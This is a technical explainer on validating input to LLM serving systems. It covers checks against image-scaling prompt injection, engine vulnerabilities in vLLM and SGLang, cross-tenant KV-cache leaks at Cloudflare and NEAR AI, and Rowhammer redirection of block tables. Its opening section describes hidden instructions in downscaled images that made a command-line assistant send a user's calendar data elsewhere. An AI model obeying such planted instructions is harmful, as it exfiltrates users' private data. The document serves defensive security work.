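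Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this attack on several Google products and other services. In one test, an innocent-looking image led a command-line assistant to send a user's calendar data to an outside address. The assistant's settings approved every tool call automatically, which made the attack much easier. One of the products showed the user the full-size image while the model received the scaled-down one.

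A service should resize an image before inspecting it, and show the user the resized version. Trail of Bits prefers not to shrink images at all and to limit the dimensions of uploads instead.

The attack succeeds much more often when the image is shrunk further. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 images with hidden instructions. They counted a success when a model read the instruction in the reduced image but not at 512 by 512 pixels. The average success rate across four commercial models was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 5.60% at 336 by 336. A document assistant has little reason to shrink a page to 64 by 64 pixels, a size at which a person couldn't read it.

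Blurring or compressing the images hardly changed the attacks' success rate. It worked better to compare each image with nine reduced versions and reject it if text appeared only in the reduced ones. This cut the success rate on one model from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 harmless images, but it requires ten readings per image.

### Limits on rate and length

A rate limit mainly slows down attackers who need many attempts, and doesn't affect an attack that works the first time. OWASP calculates that an attack requiring 10,000 requests takes about a week at one request per minute. It recommends a limit for each user and another for all users together, since an attacker may open many accounts.

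AWS's *GENSEC04-BP02 Sanitize and validate user inputs to foundation models* recommends limits on characters and tokens. The service can count characters when the input arrives, but it can count all the tokens only after it has added the system prompt, history and documents. If the total is too high, refusing the request is safer than cutting the text, because the cut may remove the condition from an instruction.

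### Learning what normal data looks like

Statistical checks derive their rules from past data. Much current practice comes from *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), a Google paper by Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues that is usually cited as Breck et al. The paper argues that input errors can cancel out any gain in a model's speed or accuracy, and that engineers should treat data as a production asset in its own right.

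One such check is a learned schema. Software builds it from past records by noting each field's type, how often the field is present and which values occur. If the freight company's invoices have always been in euros, pounds or dollars, the schema flags "EURO" as an error. It also flags the first genuine invoice in Norwegian kroner, so a person has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong. If the past records contained incomes in the wrong unit, the learned range will accept new incomes with the same error.

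A second check compares whole distributions. TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source tool, looks for differences between training data and live data, and between one day's data and the next. It measures day-to-day change with the L-infinity distance:

d(p, q) = maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of category i in the old data and qᵢ is its share in the new data. Suppose 70% of the freight company's uploads last month were PDFs, 20% were images and 10% were plain text, and today the shares are 55%, 36% and 9%. The differences are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.01, so the distance is 0.16. With a threshold of 0.1, the service raises an alarm and can identify images as the cause. Perhaps a scanner has started saving pages in a different format.

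The distance stays small when a change is spread over many categories. If 100 categories each hold 1% of the data, and half of them vanish while the other half double, the distance is 0.01, although half of the data has moved. The operator of a shared service also has to choose whether to compare data for the whole service or for each tenant. If the freight company sends 1% of all requests, even a complete change in its files moves the service-wide shares by at most 0.01. Separate statistics for each tenant solve this but are noisy for small tenants. With 20 uploads a day and a true image share of 20%, the daily share typically differs from 20% by about 9 percentage points by chance.

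*Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, a later review from Amazon by Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, still lists validation as a central challenge, because subtle changes in data can make a model behave unpredictably. It calls for checks that are well calibrated and work at scale.

Out-of-distribution detection judges single inputs by how much they differ from the training data. OWASP's example is a self-driving car that has learned to recognise vehicles, pedestrians, cats and dogs, and then meets a horse. A cheap method is to treat low confidence as a warning, but softmax can be confident about a shoe in a classifier for pets. For tables of numbers, OWASP recommends measures such as the Mahalanobis distance:

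D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

In this formula, x is the list of values in the new input, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is a table of how the values vary together. Suppose the weight of a shipment and its number of pallets have a correlation of 0.9. A shipment two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. A shipment two above on weight and two below on pallets has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is remarkable alone.

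Unusual inputs are often harmless, and attackers design adversarial examples to look normal.

### Reject, repair or quarantine

When a check fails, the service can reject the input, repair it, or quarantine it for a closer look. Rejection suits clear errors that the sender can fix, such as a missing field. Being rejected is annoying, but the user learns that something is wrong.

Repairing input is convenient but riskier than rejecting it. Converting text to Unicode's NFC form is safe because it preserves the meaning, but filling in a missing income with the average invents a fact. Repairs can also create what they were meant to remove. In GitHub's example, a filter deletes every "../" from a file path because that sequence leads to the folder above. Given "....//", the filter deletes the middle and leaves "../". MITRE lists validating before filtering as a separate weakness, and the remedy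 is to check the input again after every repair.

Quarantine suits uncertain cases, such as a file that parses but looks unlike anything the tenant has sent before. It takes time, and the service must keep the quarantined file as private as any other.

The choice depends heavily on false alarms. At one million valid requests a day, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate blocks

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 valid requests a day

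A user who sends 50 requests a day would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors are independent. If the service quarantined the 10,000 requests instead and staff spent one minute on each, it would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If there were also 100 attacks a day and the check caught 90 of them, fewer than 1% of the alarms staff reviewed would be real.

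Small tests can't show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. Zhao and colleagues' image check rejected none of 70 harmless images, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4% at the 95% confidence level. Statistical checks are therefore better for deciding what to log or inspect than what to block. A test for valid UTF-8 can reject input outright because the input is either valid or it isn't.

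### One request from start to finish

A dispatcher attaches a PDF and asks a document assistant, "Does this delivery note match contract ２０４１７?" The contract number is in full-width digits because the dispatcher copied it from a Japanese customer's email. The client program also sends the number in a separate field, along with a page range of 3 to 9 and a maximum reply length. The limits below are invented.

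1. **Size:** The request is 2.4 megabytes, well under the limit of 20.
2. **Encoding:** Every text field is valid UTF-8.
3. **Normalisation:** The service keeps the question in NFC. The contract number is an identifier, so NFKC turns it into "20417".
4. **Schema:** The reply length arrives as the text "500 tokens", but the schema requires a whole number. The service refuses the request and names the field. The client program sends 500 instead, and the new request passes.
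5. **Ranges:** The contract number has five digits, the page numbers are positive, and 500 is between 1 and 4,000.
6. **Relations:** Page 3 comes before page 9. Whether the file has nine pages is still unknown.
7. **File parsing:** The file is a genuine PDF with 12 pages, so page 9 exists. Page 5 includes a pasted chat log with the name of a control token, which the tokenizer encodes as ordinary characters. Page 7 is a scan of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels. The service reduces it to the 1,200 by 1,600 that its model accepts, inspects that version and shows it to the dispatcher.
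8. **Rate and length:** This is the dispatcher's fourth request in a minute, and the limit is 60. The system prompt and tool descriptions take 3,000 tokens, the six text pages 3,600, the scan 2,000, the question about 12 and the reply up to 500. The total of 9,112 leaves plenty of room for the contract under a limit of 32,000.

The statistical check notes that full-width digits are rare at the freight company. It logs this and lets the request continue.

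The delivery note may still be false, since a PDF that lists twelve pallets when only ten arrived can be as well formed as an accurate one. The contract number has also passed every test, but contract 20417 belongs to the law firm. The number doesn't show who owns the contract, so the service has to look up the owner and compare it with the tenant in the dispatcher's credential.

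## Checking what reaches the model and its serving engine

After the dispatcher's delivery note passes the checks on user input, the application still has to build the model input. It adds retrieved documents and the assistant's earlier replies, and arranges everything in a template, the pattern of headings and control tokens that a particular chat model requires. The resulting prompt differs in length and content from the note that was checked.

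The dispatcher's request came to 9,112 tokens, under the limit of 32,000. Suppose the assistant then queries the freight company's order system and gets back a table of 25,000 tokens. With the same room for a reply, the next model input needs 34,112 tokens. A service that counts tokens only when a user's message arrives would miss the excess, because the dispatcher hasn't sent anything new. Earlier replies can also change length in tokens, because the application stores them as text and the tokenizer may split that text differently from the way the model first produced it.

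The template itself can be dangerous, because it can contain program instructions and often comes inside the downloaded model file. CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes such a flaw in SGLang, listed as CVE-2026-5760 in a public catalogue of security flaws. A template in a malicious model file could run its own code on the server once a request reached the engine's route for ranking documents. Operators should treat a downloaded template as a program.

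### Interfaces that skip a step

Normally the tokenizer turns text into token numbers, and the model looks up each one in a table to get its embedding, which is a list of numbers. For images, an image encoder produces similar lists, called image features.

Some engines let a client skip these steps and send token numbers, embeddings or image features directly. As eSecurity Planet's *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* explains, vLLM accepts prompt embeddings so that advanced applications can send vectors they have already computed. But the skipped components also work as checks. A tokenizer that matches its model never outputs a number outside the model's vocabulary, and the embedding table always returns vectors of the right length. When the client supplies these inputs, the engine has to check them itself.

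A client that sends token numbers directly can also include the numbers reserved for control tokens, bypassing the encoding that keeps those tokens out of user text. A provider that offers this interface to tenants should refuse reserved numbers or accept them only from its own applications.

### What the engine has to enforce

In the conditions below, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, r the maximum reply length in tokens, V the vocabulary size and d the embedding length. L is the context limit, the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. The KV cache has N blocks of b tokens each.

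| Condition | Formula | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is not empty | n ≥ 1 | An empty list of token numbers |
| Every token number exists | tᵢ is a whole number and 0 ≤ tᵢ < V | Token 128,000 in a vocabulary numbered 0 to 127,999 |
| The array has the expected shape | shape(X) = (n, d) | 1,024 values per token instead of 4,096 |
| The values have a permitted type | type(X) ∈ {float16, bfloat16, float32} | An array of text |
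| Every value is finite | −∞ < xᵢⱼ < ∞ | NaN or infinity |
| Prompt and reply fit the context | n + r ≤ L | 34,112 tokens with a limit of 32,000 |
| Prompt and reply fit in memory | ⌈(n + r) / b⌉ ≤ N | A prompt larger than the whole KV cache |

Even the simplest of these checks, returning an error for an empty token list, was missing from SGLang until version 0.4.5, according to release notes on SourceForge.

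A token number past the end of the embedding table can harm other tenants. In PyTorch, the software library vLLM and SGLang use to run their models, a failed lookup on a GPU typically leaves the whole process unusable until somebody restarts it. Many models also pad the table to a round number of rows. A token number in the padding doesn't cause a crash, but it gives the model an untrained embedding, so the engine should check token numbers against the real vocabulary rather than the table size.

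The largest number that float16 can hold is 65,504, so a value of 70,000 is finite when it arrives as float32 but becomes infinity when the engine converts it to float16. The test for finite values therefore has to come after the conversion. NaN can also get past a mask that hides another request's values by multiplying them by zero, because zero times NaN is still NaN.

The engine needs to distinguish requests that can never fit in memory from those that don't fit yet. Suppose a model needs 128 kilobytes of KV cache per token and the GPU has 24 gigabytes free for it. The cache then holds 187,500 tokens, or 11,718 blocks of 16 tokens. The dispatcher's 9,112 tokens take 570 blocks, so about 20 such requests fit at once, and the twenty-first can wait. A 200,000-token prompt would wait forever, so the engine has to refuse it even if the model's context limit is 256,000 tokens.

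Some tokens that count toward these limits are never shown to users. In speculative decoding, a small, fast component predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. These predicted tokens also take up space in the cache. Local Model Watch's *SGLang v1.0.0公開* (2026), a Japanese summary of SGLang's release notes, lists a fixed bug in which speculative decoding near the context limit wrote into areas that belonged to other requests. Over-long prompts also led to the leak at Cloudflare.

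### Malformed prompt embeddings in vLLM

In November 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2025-62164, a flaw in how the engine loaded prompt embeddings. It involved sparse arrays, which save space by listing only the nonzero values, each with its row and column. To use such an array, the software creates a full one and writes each listed value into its place.

An array for 10 tokens with 4,096 values each has 40,960 places. If an entry is labeled as row 12, its computed place is at least 12 × 4,096 = 49,152, which is outside the array. Without a check, the program writes the value there, over whatever the server keeps in that part of its memory.

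vLLM's code did check the input, as the advisory reproduced in CIRCL's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) shows. It confirmed that the client had sent an array and that the values were of a permitted type, then expanded the array without testing the rows and columns. The result could be a crash, and potentially an attacker's code running on the server. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates it important rather than moderate, partly because an attacker could reach it over the network without logging in. An assessment of 24 November in MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* recorded no exploitation.

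PyTorch has its own test for sparse arrays, but it was off. The original advisory attributes this to a change in PyTorch 2.8.0. According to the follow-up in OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj*, the test has been off since around version 2.0 for speed.

The repair took three attempts. Version 0.11.1 only turned prompt embeddings off by default, so servers that turned them on were still exposed. The January 2026 follow-up added the missing check that every row and column number is non-negative and within bounds. NixOS, a Linux project that tracks security flaws in the software it distributes, lists versions before 0.13.0 as lacking this check.

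The later failure, CVE-2026-73557, came from requests running at the same time. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* explains that vLLM turned on PyTorch's test through a setting shared by the whole process. Each request saved the current setting, turned the test on, and restored the saved setting when it finished. If a second request started while the test was on, the first could finish and turn it off before the second loaded its array, leaving that array untested. Version 0.26.0 fixed this. Checks in a shared engine have to be set separately for each request, because a shared setting that works for one request at a time can fail when two overlap.

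### Image embeddings of the wrong size

vLLM 0.11.1 also addressed CVE-2025-62372. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62372 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, users could crash an engine by sending image embeddings with the right number of dimensions but the wrong shape. If a model expects 576 rows of 4,096 values, an array with 576 rows of 1,024 has two dimensions as well. vLLM counted the dimensions and didn't compare their sizes.

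The flaw had existed since version 0.5.5, when vLLM first accepted image embeddings, and it affected even models that didn't support such input. For those models, GitHub's *GHSA-wv77-2vpf-vmmg* reports that the engine crashed while validating the array. This check ran deep inside the engine, where an error stopped the process instead of just rejecting the request. For models that did support image embeddings, the engine crashed when it tried to copy the array into the rest of the prompt.

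The first fix was again a switch that turned the feature off by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) also suggests limiting access to trusted users or refusing all images, though it acknowledges that refusing images defeats the purpose of a vision model.

### How one request stops everyone

A request can also crash an engine without breaking any rule. vLLM's request format allows a client to send embeddings without text. In CVE-2026-55514, the code that calculated positions for certain image and video models needed token numbers, which these requests lacked. According to GitLab's advisory database, a failed assertion (a check that stops the program) then shut down the entire server. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55514* explains that the calculation needed only the prompt's length, so version 0.24.0 fixed the problem by supplying a list of placeholder token numbers of that length.

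If one of 64 requests in progress stops the engine, the other 63 fail too. The server must then reload the model, which would take nearly two minutes for the 560 gigabytes of Kimi K2.5 at an assumed 5 gigabytes a second. One such request every two minutes would keep the engine down almost all the time, and a limit of 60 requests a minute would not block these requests. Automatic retries can spread the damage, because a router may resend the same request to one server after another.

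Engines therefore need to treat a failed check as an error in only that request. The part that receives requests can run in a separate process from the model and return an error before the input reaches the model's process.

Clients can also stop an engine through its administrative routes. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang versions up to 0.5.19 that let a remote client stop the engine through its route for recording statistics, without logging in. As of October 2026, the project had not yet accepted the proposed fix.

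### Input that SGLang ran as code

CVE-2026-111391, a vulnerability in SGLang, had worse consequences than a crash. SGLang has an optional debugging feature, the dumper, that saves a model's internal values for inspection. Developers can send it a filter that selects which values to save. SGLang evaluated the filter as Python code, with restrictions that an attacker could escape.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) lists versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 as affected and rates the severity 9.2 out of 10. The attack worked only if the operator had opened the dumper's network port, which required no login. The next time the model processed a batch, the attacker's code would run inside the scheduler, the process that handles every tenant's requests, where the application's ownership checks don't apply.

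CERT/CC had warned about the dumper flaw, CVE-2026-15971, and five other flaws in SGLang in July 2026. No patches existed then, and CERT/CC had tried and failed to coordinate with the project's maintainers. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15971* (2026) listed versions up to 0.5.15 as affected, so the October record suggests that the weakness survived several more releases.

Another of the July flaws involved pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object, so loading pickle data can run code. SGLang tried to block dangerous instructions by listing them, but the list was incomplete. The maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack, which stores only data. A debugging filter can also be limited to data. If it accepts only a field name, a comparison such as "greater than" and a number, software can read it without running it as code.

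### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI sells access to open models and promises privacy even from itself. On Sunday 8 November 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang and ran code on one of its inference servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) lists what the attacker reached:

- requests in progress on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode, which the attacker could have observed
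- account details of about 100 users of Private Chat, a discontinued product, including names, email addresses and some balances
- the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system
- access keys of two cloud customers, which appeared in logs

The company found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It fixed the flaw on all its servers, replaced its credentials and notified the users whose accounts or agents it knew the attacker had reached. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that NEAR AI has not said whether it also contacted people whose requests only passed through the server. The company also has not said whether those people included users of Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which runs some of its chats on NEAR AI's protected machines.

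NEAR AI gave no CVE number and named no affected versions, so its report doesn't establish which flaw the attacker used. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reconstructs the attack partly from NEAR AI's public configuration files. In this account, the attack took place between 6 and 8 November and combined two faults. SGLang has a route for updating a model's weights that can turn the data it receives into running code, and NEAR AI had never set the administrator password that should protect it. A bug in the company's own proxy, the program that forwards outside requests to the engine, let a request reach that route.

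If Miller is right, the missing password was already public knowledge. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had noted it in a public review in August. In September it added that only the proxy protected the routes from outside access. Its reviewers missed that one route could run code and that the proxy had a security flaw.

### What confidential computing protects

NEAR AI's confidential mode relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory, so neither the operator's staff nor the software that manages the machine can read it. The hardware also signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside. A client can check the attestation against the published code before sending an encrypted prompt.

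The model can't work on the encrypted prompt, though, so software inside the environment has to decrypt it for SGLang. An attacker who runs code inside SGLang's process can then read the decrypted text. As NEAR AI put it, confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

An attestation doesn't help here either, because it identifies the code but doesn't check its quality. A version of SGLang with a serious flaw still gets a valid certificate if it matches the published version. The encryption also surrounds the whole engine, so if the freight company and the law firm share an engine inside one protected environment, the hardware doesn't separate the dispatcher's blocks from the solicitor's.

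Confidential computing can also fail because of how providers use it. Miller reports that attackers breached another provider, Phala, on a server running in a bypass mode meant for developers. In a third service, Venice, the key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request. Anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have substituted their own key and read the answers.

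The technology is still useful against a curious employee or an attacker who has taken over the host machine. The 18 agents at NEAR AI ran outside the protected environment and lost their stored history. On the confidential server, the company reports that only requests in progress that day were exposed. But tenants who rely on confidential mode need the provider to check input and repair the engine promptly.

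### SGLang 1.0 refuses what it used to adjust

SGLang's developers released version 1.0 on 4 December 2026. Earlier versions often changed or ignored settings they couldn't honour, logged a warning and kept running. *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), published by LMSYS, the organisation behind the project, sets a new rule: "A silent override is a bug." The engine now refuses some faulty settings at startup and answers some faulty requests with a 4xx code, the class of web errors used when the client's request is at fault.

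Operators can choose how many steps ahead speculative decoding guesses. SGLang supported only one step with two of the methods, so it reduced any higher number to 1 and continued with a warning. With those methods, it now fails to start if the number is higher than 1. Invalid values in environment variables, which configure a program from outside, also stop it, whereas earlier versions used the default.

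The change that most clearly improves security is to the administrative routes, including the one for updating weights. According to Local Model Watch, these routes now refuse every request unless the operator has set a separate administrator key. In Miller's account of the NEAR AI breach, this requirement would have closed the route even with the faulty proxy in front of it.

Version 1.0 doesn't apply the rule everywhere. PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a Korean guide to the release, counts five remaining silent overrides. For instance, on certain AMD chips the engine compresses one model's weights to about 4 bits per number by default, which can change the model's answers. The release also doesn't include two security fixes. One blocks image and video addresses that point into the operator's private network, a type of request that CERT/CC had warned about in July.

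### When to refuse

Tolerating odd settings helped SGLang grow. LMSYS says the project put speed of development ahead of stable interfaces for most of its history, making more than 150 releases in under three years and supporting many new models on the day they came out. A server that adjusts an odd setting and starts anyway is convenient for a developer trying a model on unfamiliar hardware.

Strictness can delay security fixes. SGLang 1.0 refuses to start if the operator's command includes certain old options that never had any effect. Operators learn from the error message that they can delete these options, but a company with hundreds of servers may still postpone the upgrade, leaving its tenants on an engine with the bug that wrote into other requests' memory. A period of warnings before each removal reduces this problem, and LMSYS promises one for the documented interfaces of later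 1.x versions.

For settings that affect access or memory, refusing to start is still the better choice. The refusal happens before any tenant has sent a request, and the operator sees the error at once, whereas a warning in a log may go unread for months. The engine should also refuse malformed requests immediately, since guessing the intended meaning of a wrongly shaped array may lead it to answer a different request from the one the user meant to send. A warning is enough for an outdated option that does nothing.

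Speed is a weak reason to skip checks on incoming arrays. PyTorch's developers have to consider programs that create millions of sparse arrays, where checking each one could add noticeable time, but a serving engine needs to check a client's array only once, when it arrives. For a prompt of 1,000 embeddings with 4,096 values each, the engine checks about 4.1 million numbers. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 trillion multiplications and additions to process the same prompt, or about four million for every number checked.

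## Leftover data in shared GPU memory

A serving engine uses a block table to find each request's blocks in GPU memory. Each request in progress has a row in the table that lists its block numbers in order.

Suppose a block holds 16 tokens and the dispatcher's row begins with 17, 4 and 902. To find token 35, counting from 0, the engine divides 35 by 16. The quotient, 2, leads to the third entry, block 902, and the remainder, 3, leads to the fourth slot in that block. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, a study of attacks on these tables, write the lookup for position p of request u as

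block = Tᵤ[⌊p / B⌋], slot = p mod B

where Tᵤ is the request's row and B is the number of tokens per block. Nothing stored in block 902 identifies the dispatcher. The block belongs to the dispatcher only because its number is in the dispatcher's row.

### Why engines overwrite old blocks

When a request ends, its keys and values stay in memory until another request overwrites them. Cornelißen explains that engines commonly skip clearing this memory to save time. This is normally safe because a request writes to every slot before reading it. For example, a 17-token prompt fills one block and one slot of the next. The other 15 slots may still hold part of the solicitor's contract, but the engine stops reading after the seventeenth token.

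The engine therefore relies on the rule that, for a request of n tokens, the slot the table gives for each position from 0 to n − 1 holds what that request last wrote there. With prefix caching, the slot may instead hold what an earlier request wrote for the same opening text. The rule breaks if the request never wrote to the slot, if another request wrote to it later, or if the table points to the wrong block. All three have happened, the last so far only in experiments.

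GPU makers had a similar problem in hardware. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits reported in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear their local memory between programs. One program could therefore read what another had left in this small, fast memory inside the GPU's processing units. On one AMD card, a listening program recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a piece of a language model's work. This added up to about 181 megabytes over one answer from a 7-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the answer. The makers responded with patches and new chips.

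That attack required running a program on the victim's GPU, which a customer who only sends prompts can't do. But the hardware fixes don't help inside a serving engine, because the GPU separates one program from another, and an engine is a single program that reads and writes its own memory for every tenant.

### The GLM-5.3 leak at Cloudflare

On 27 August 2026, Cloudflare added GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to its Workers AI service. For the next two weeks, some replies to very long prompts contained text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang.

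Cloudflare ran prefill and decode on separate servers. SGLang's *PD Disaggregation* explains that this keeps new prompts from interrupting replies in progress. The model's context limit was 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on the prefill servers could hold only 681,280, so the limit allowed prompts that were too long to fit in the cache.

According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), Cloudflare knew about the gap before the launch, but its engineers expected SGLang to return an error for such prompts. SGLang did mark them as rejected, and replaced each one with a single-token placeholder. A later check tested whether the request had finished but not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the placeholder continued through the system like a normal prompt.

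The prefill server wrote one block for the placeholder, but the decode server had reserved enough blocks for the whole prompt and read all of them. At 16 tokens per block, a 700,000-token prompt would take 43,750 blocks, so 43,749 of them would have kept whatever they held before. The customer received a fluent answer and HTTP status code 200 (success).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | An SGLang user reports that aborted prefill requests make decode generate garbage |
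| 27 August | Cloudflare launches GLM-5.3 |
| 8 September | Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reports the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme |
| 9 September | Cloudflare declares an incident, reproduces the leak within 25 minutes and withdraws the model from public use at 14:00 UTC |
| 9 September, 19:40 UTC | The model returns with a corrected configuration and a patched engine |
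| 26 October | Cloudflare and the SGLang team publish their accounts |

In total, 155 replies contained other customers' data, and all of them responded to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. One reply could contain text from several earlier requests, so the number of customers whose data leaked may be quite different. Cloudflare found no sign that anybody had exploited the fault on purpose. The prompts looked like normal work with long documents.

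### Two missed warnings

Seven weeks before the launch, the July bug report described the same SGLang fault as nonsense output. A developer testing an engine alone would see only fragments of their own earlier prompts, so they would have little reason to suspect a leak. In a shared engine, unexplained nonsense should count as a possible leak until somebody finds the cause.

Before the launch, Cloudflare tested status codes, speed and streaming but not the content of the answers, so a reply containing leaked data would have passed. One question about the last page of a 700,000-token document would probably have exposed the problem, because the model had never received that page.

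Digital Matters notes that Cloudflare's status page entry for 9 September was titled "Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors" and did not mention data exposure. Cloudflare published the full account almost seven weeks later. Some delay was reasonable because it meant other operators of SGLang had a fixed version to install before the details became public. That is a weaker reason for not warning the affected customers privately, and Cloudflare does not state in its account whether it warned them.

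Cloudflare enlarged the prefill memory to about 2.04 million tokens, slightly less than two maximum-length prompts. It patched SGLang to reject over-long prompts before any data moves between servers, and now compares memory size with context length before each deployment. It also added protection against timing faults when memory passes from one machine to another.

### The leak block by block

A smaller version shows where a check could have stopped the leak. Tenant A is the law firm and tenant B is the freight company. The context limit is six blocks, but the prefill server has memory for only four. On the decode server, blocks D1 to D5 still hold a contract from A's finished request. B now sends a prompt that needs five blocks.

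The order of steps follows NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving software, in which the decode server reserves memory and sends the block numbers to the prefill server before prefill begins.

| Step | What happens | D1 holds | D2–D5 hold | Check or measure that would have stopped the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start-up | The engine starts with a limit of six blocks and prefill memory for four | A's contract | A's contract | Refuse to start if the limit exceeds the memory |
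| 2. Arrival | B's prompt is too long, and the engine swaps in a placeholder | A's contract | A's contract | Return an error and end the request |
| 3. Reservation | Decode reserves D1–D5 for B | A's contract | A's contract | Clear all five blocks |
| 4. Prefill | Prefill processes the placeholder and writes one block | B's placeholder | A's contract | Test whether the engine rejected the request |
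| 5. Handover | Prefill reports that it has finished | B's placeholder | A's contract | Compare blocks written (1) with blocks reserved (5) |
| 6. Decode | Decode reads D1–D5 | B's placeholder | A's contract | Compare the writer of each block with B's request |
| 7. Reply | B receives text from A's contract | B's placeholder | A's contract | None in the engine |

The block table was correct throughout. D1 to D5 belonged to B's request from step 3 onward, so a check of which request held which block would have found no errors.

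The check at step 1 takes the least work because it compares two numbers once. It has to run again whenever the model's weights, their compression or the way the engine spreads them over GPUs changes, since each affects how much memory remains for the cache. SGLang prints the size of the cache when it starts, so an operator can also compare the numbers by hand, as Cornelißen recommends.

The comparison at step 5 is more robust because it doesn't depend on why the blocks are unwritten. It would also catch a transfer that broke off halfway or a fault nobody has thought of yet. According to llm-d's *Disaggregated Serving*, a guide from an open-source project for running engines across many machines, an SGLang decode server already checks that it uses the same block size and number format as a prefill server when it first contacts one, and raises an error if they differ. That check protects the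 layout of the data but doesn't show that all of the data arrived.

### Late writes into another request's memory

While investigating the incident, the SGLang team described a class of related faults in a 26 October post, *SGLang security update: improving request isolation*. The team calls them "distributed use-after-free", after an old programming error in which a program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it, even though the memory may already have been reassigned. In SGLang, the program that keeps writing to the memory runs on a different machine from the one that released it.

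Suppose the solicitor at tenant A asks for a summary, and decode reserves D1 to D5 and sends those numbers to prefill:

1. Prefill begins to copy A's keys and values into D1 to D5.
2. The solicitor closes the browser window, and decode cancels the request.
3. Decode returns the five blocks to the pool and gives D3 to the dispatcher at tenant B.
4. Prefill, which has not yet learned of the cancellation, writes A's data into D3.

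If the write arrives after B's data, the model answers the dispatcher partly from the solicitor's contract. This can happen even when B's prompt is short and valid and A has only closed a window.

The transfer uses RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card writes directly to another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. This is fast, but no software on the decode server examines a write as it arrives. The network card checks whether the sender may write to the cache's memory region, which generally covers blocks from many requests.

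The window for such a collision is short, but cancellations can fall within it often enough for the risk to matter. The dispatcher's earlier request of 9,112 tokens would take up about 1.17 gigabytes at 128 kilobytes per token, which a network link of 400 gigabits per second moves in about 23 milliseconds. If a service received ten million such requests a day, each lasting ten seconds, and users canceled 1% of them at random moments, about 230 cancellations a day would fall within a transfer. Most would do no harm, because the late write damages something only if decode has already given the block to somebody else.

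Cornelißen reports that standard configurations had been vulnerable since SGLang's 0.4 series of early 2025. The faults affect installations that run prefill and decode on separate servers and move the cache with the transfer program Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. A single server that doesn't use such transfers is safe. Version 0.5.21 protects Mooncake and NIXL by default, but MORI needs version 0.5.22, which was released on 19 October. Some further fixes came only in 0.5.23, and older series received none. LMSYS says SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It is unclear how many of these are in installations with separate prefill and decode servers, but large providers have the strongest reasons to separate them.

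vLLM moves the data in the other direction. There, as llm-d explains, the decode server fetches the cache from the prefill server. This replaces the risk of a late write with that of a late read. If a prefill server released a block too early and gave it to another request, decode would fetch the new owner's data.

### Redirected block tables

The GLM-5.3 leak and the late writes put the wrong data in the right block. BlockJack instead leaves the data in place and changes a number in the block table, which sends the request to another tenant's block.

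Wang and colleagues built on Rowhammer, a hardware weakness known since 2014. Reading some memory rows very often can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. A flipped bit among the billions of numbers in a model's weights often has no visible effect, but in a block table, one flip can turn block 17 (10001 in binary) into block 19 (10011). Both are valid block numbers, so the new one passes a range check.

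If the flip hits the attacker's row, the model's reply to the attacker can reveal the victim's text. In one test, a user asked about flu and received advice about "Stage 2 lung cancer", the diagnosis in another user's prompt. Changing a single entry exposed the other user's text in all seven models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters.

A flip in the victim's row may be worse, because it lets the attacker's text influence the victim's answer. One test prompt described crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats. The model's normal answer was to seek immediate care for a possible heart attack. After the redirection, the model answered from an attacker's prompt about mild pain after food and stress, and gave food and stress as possible causes.

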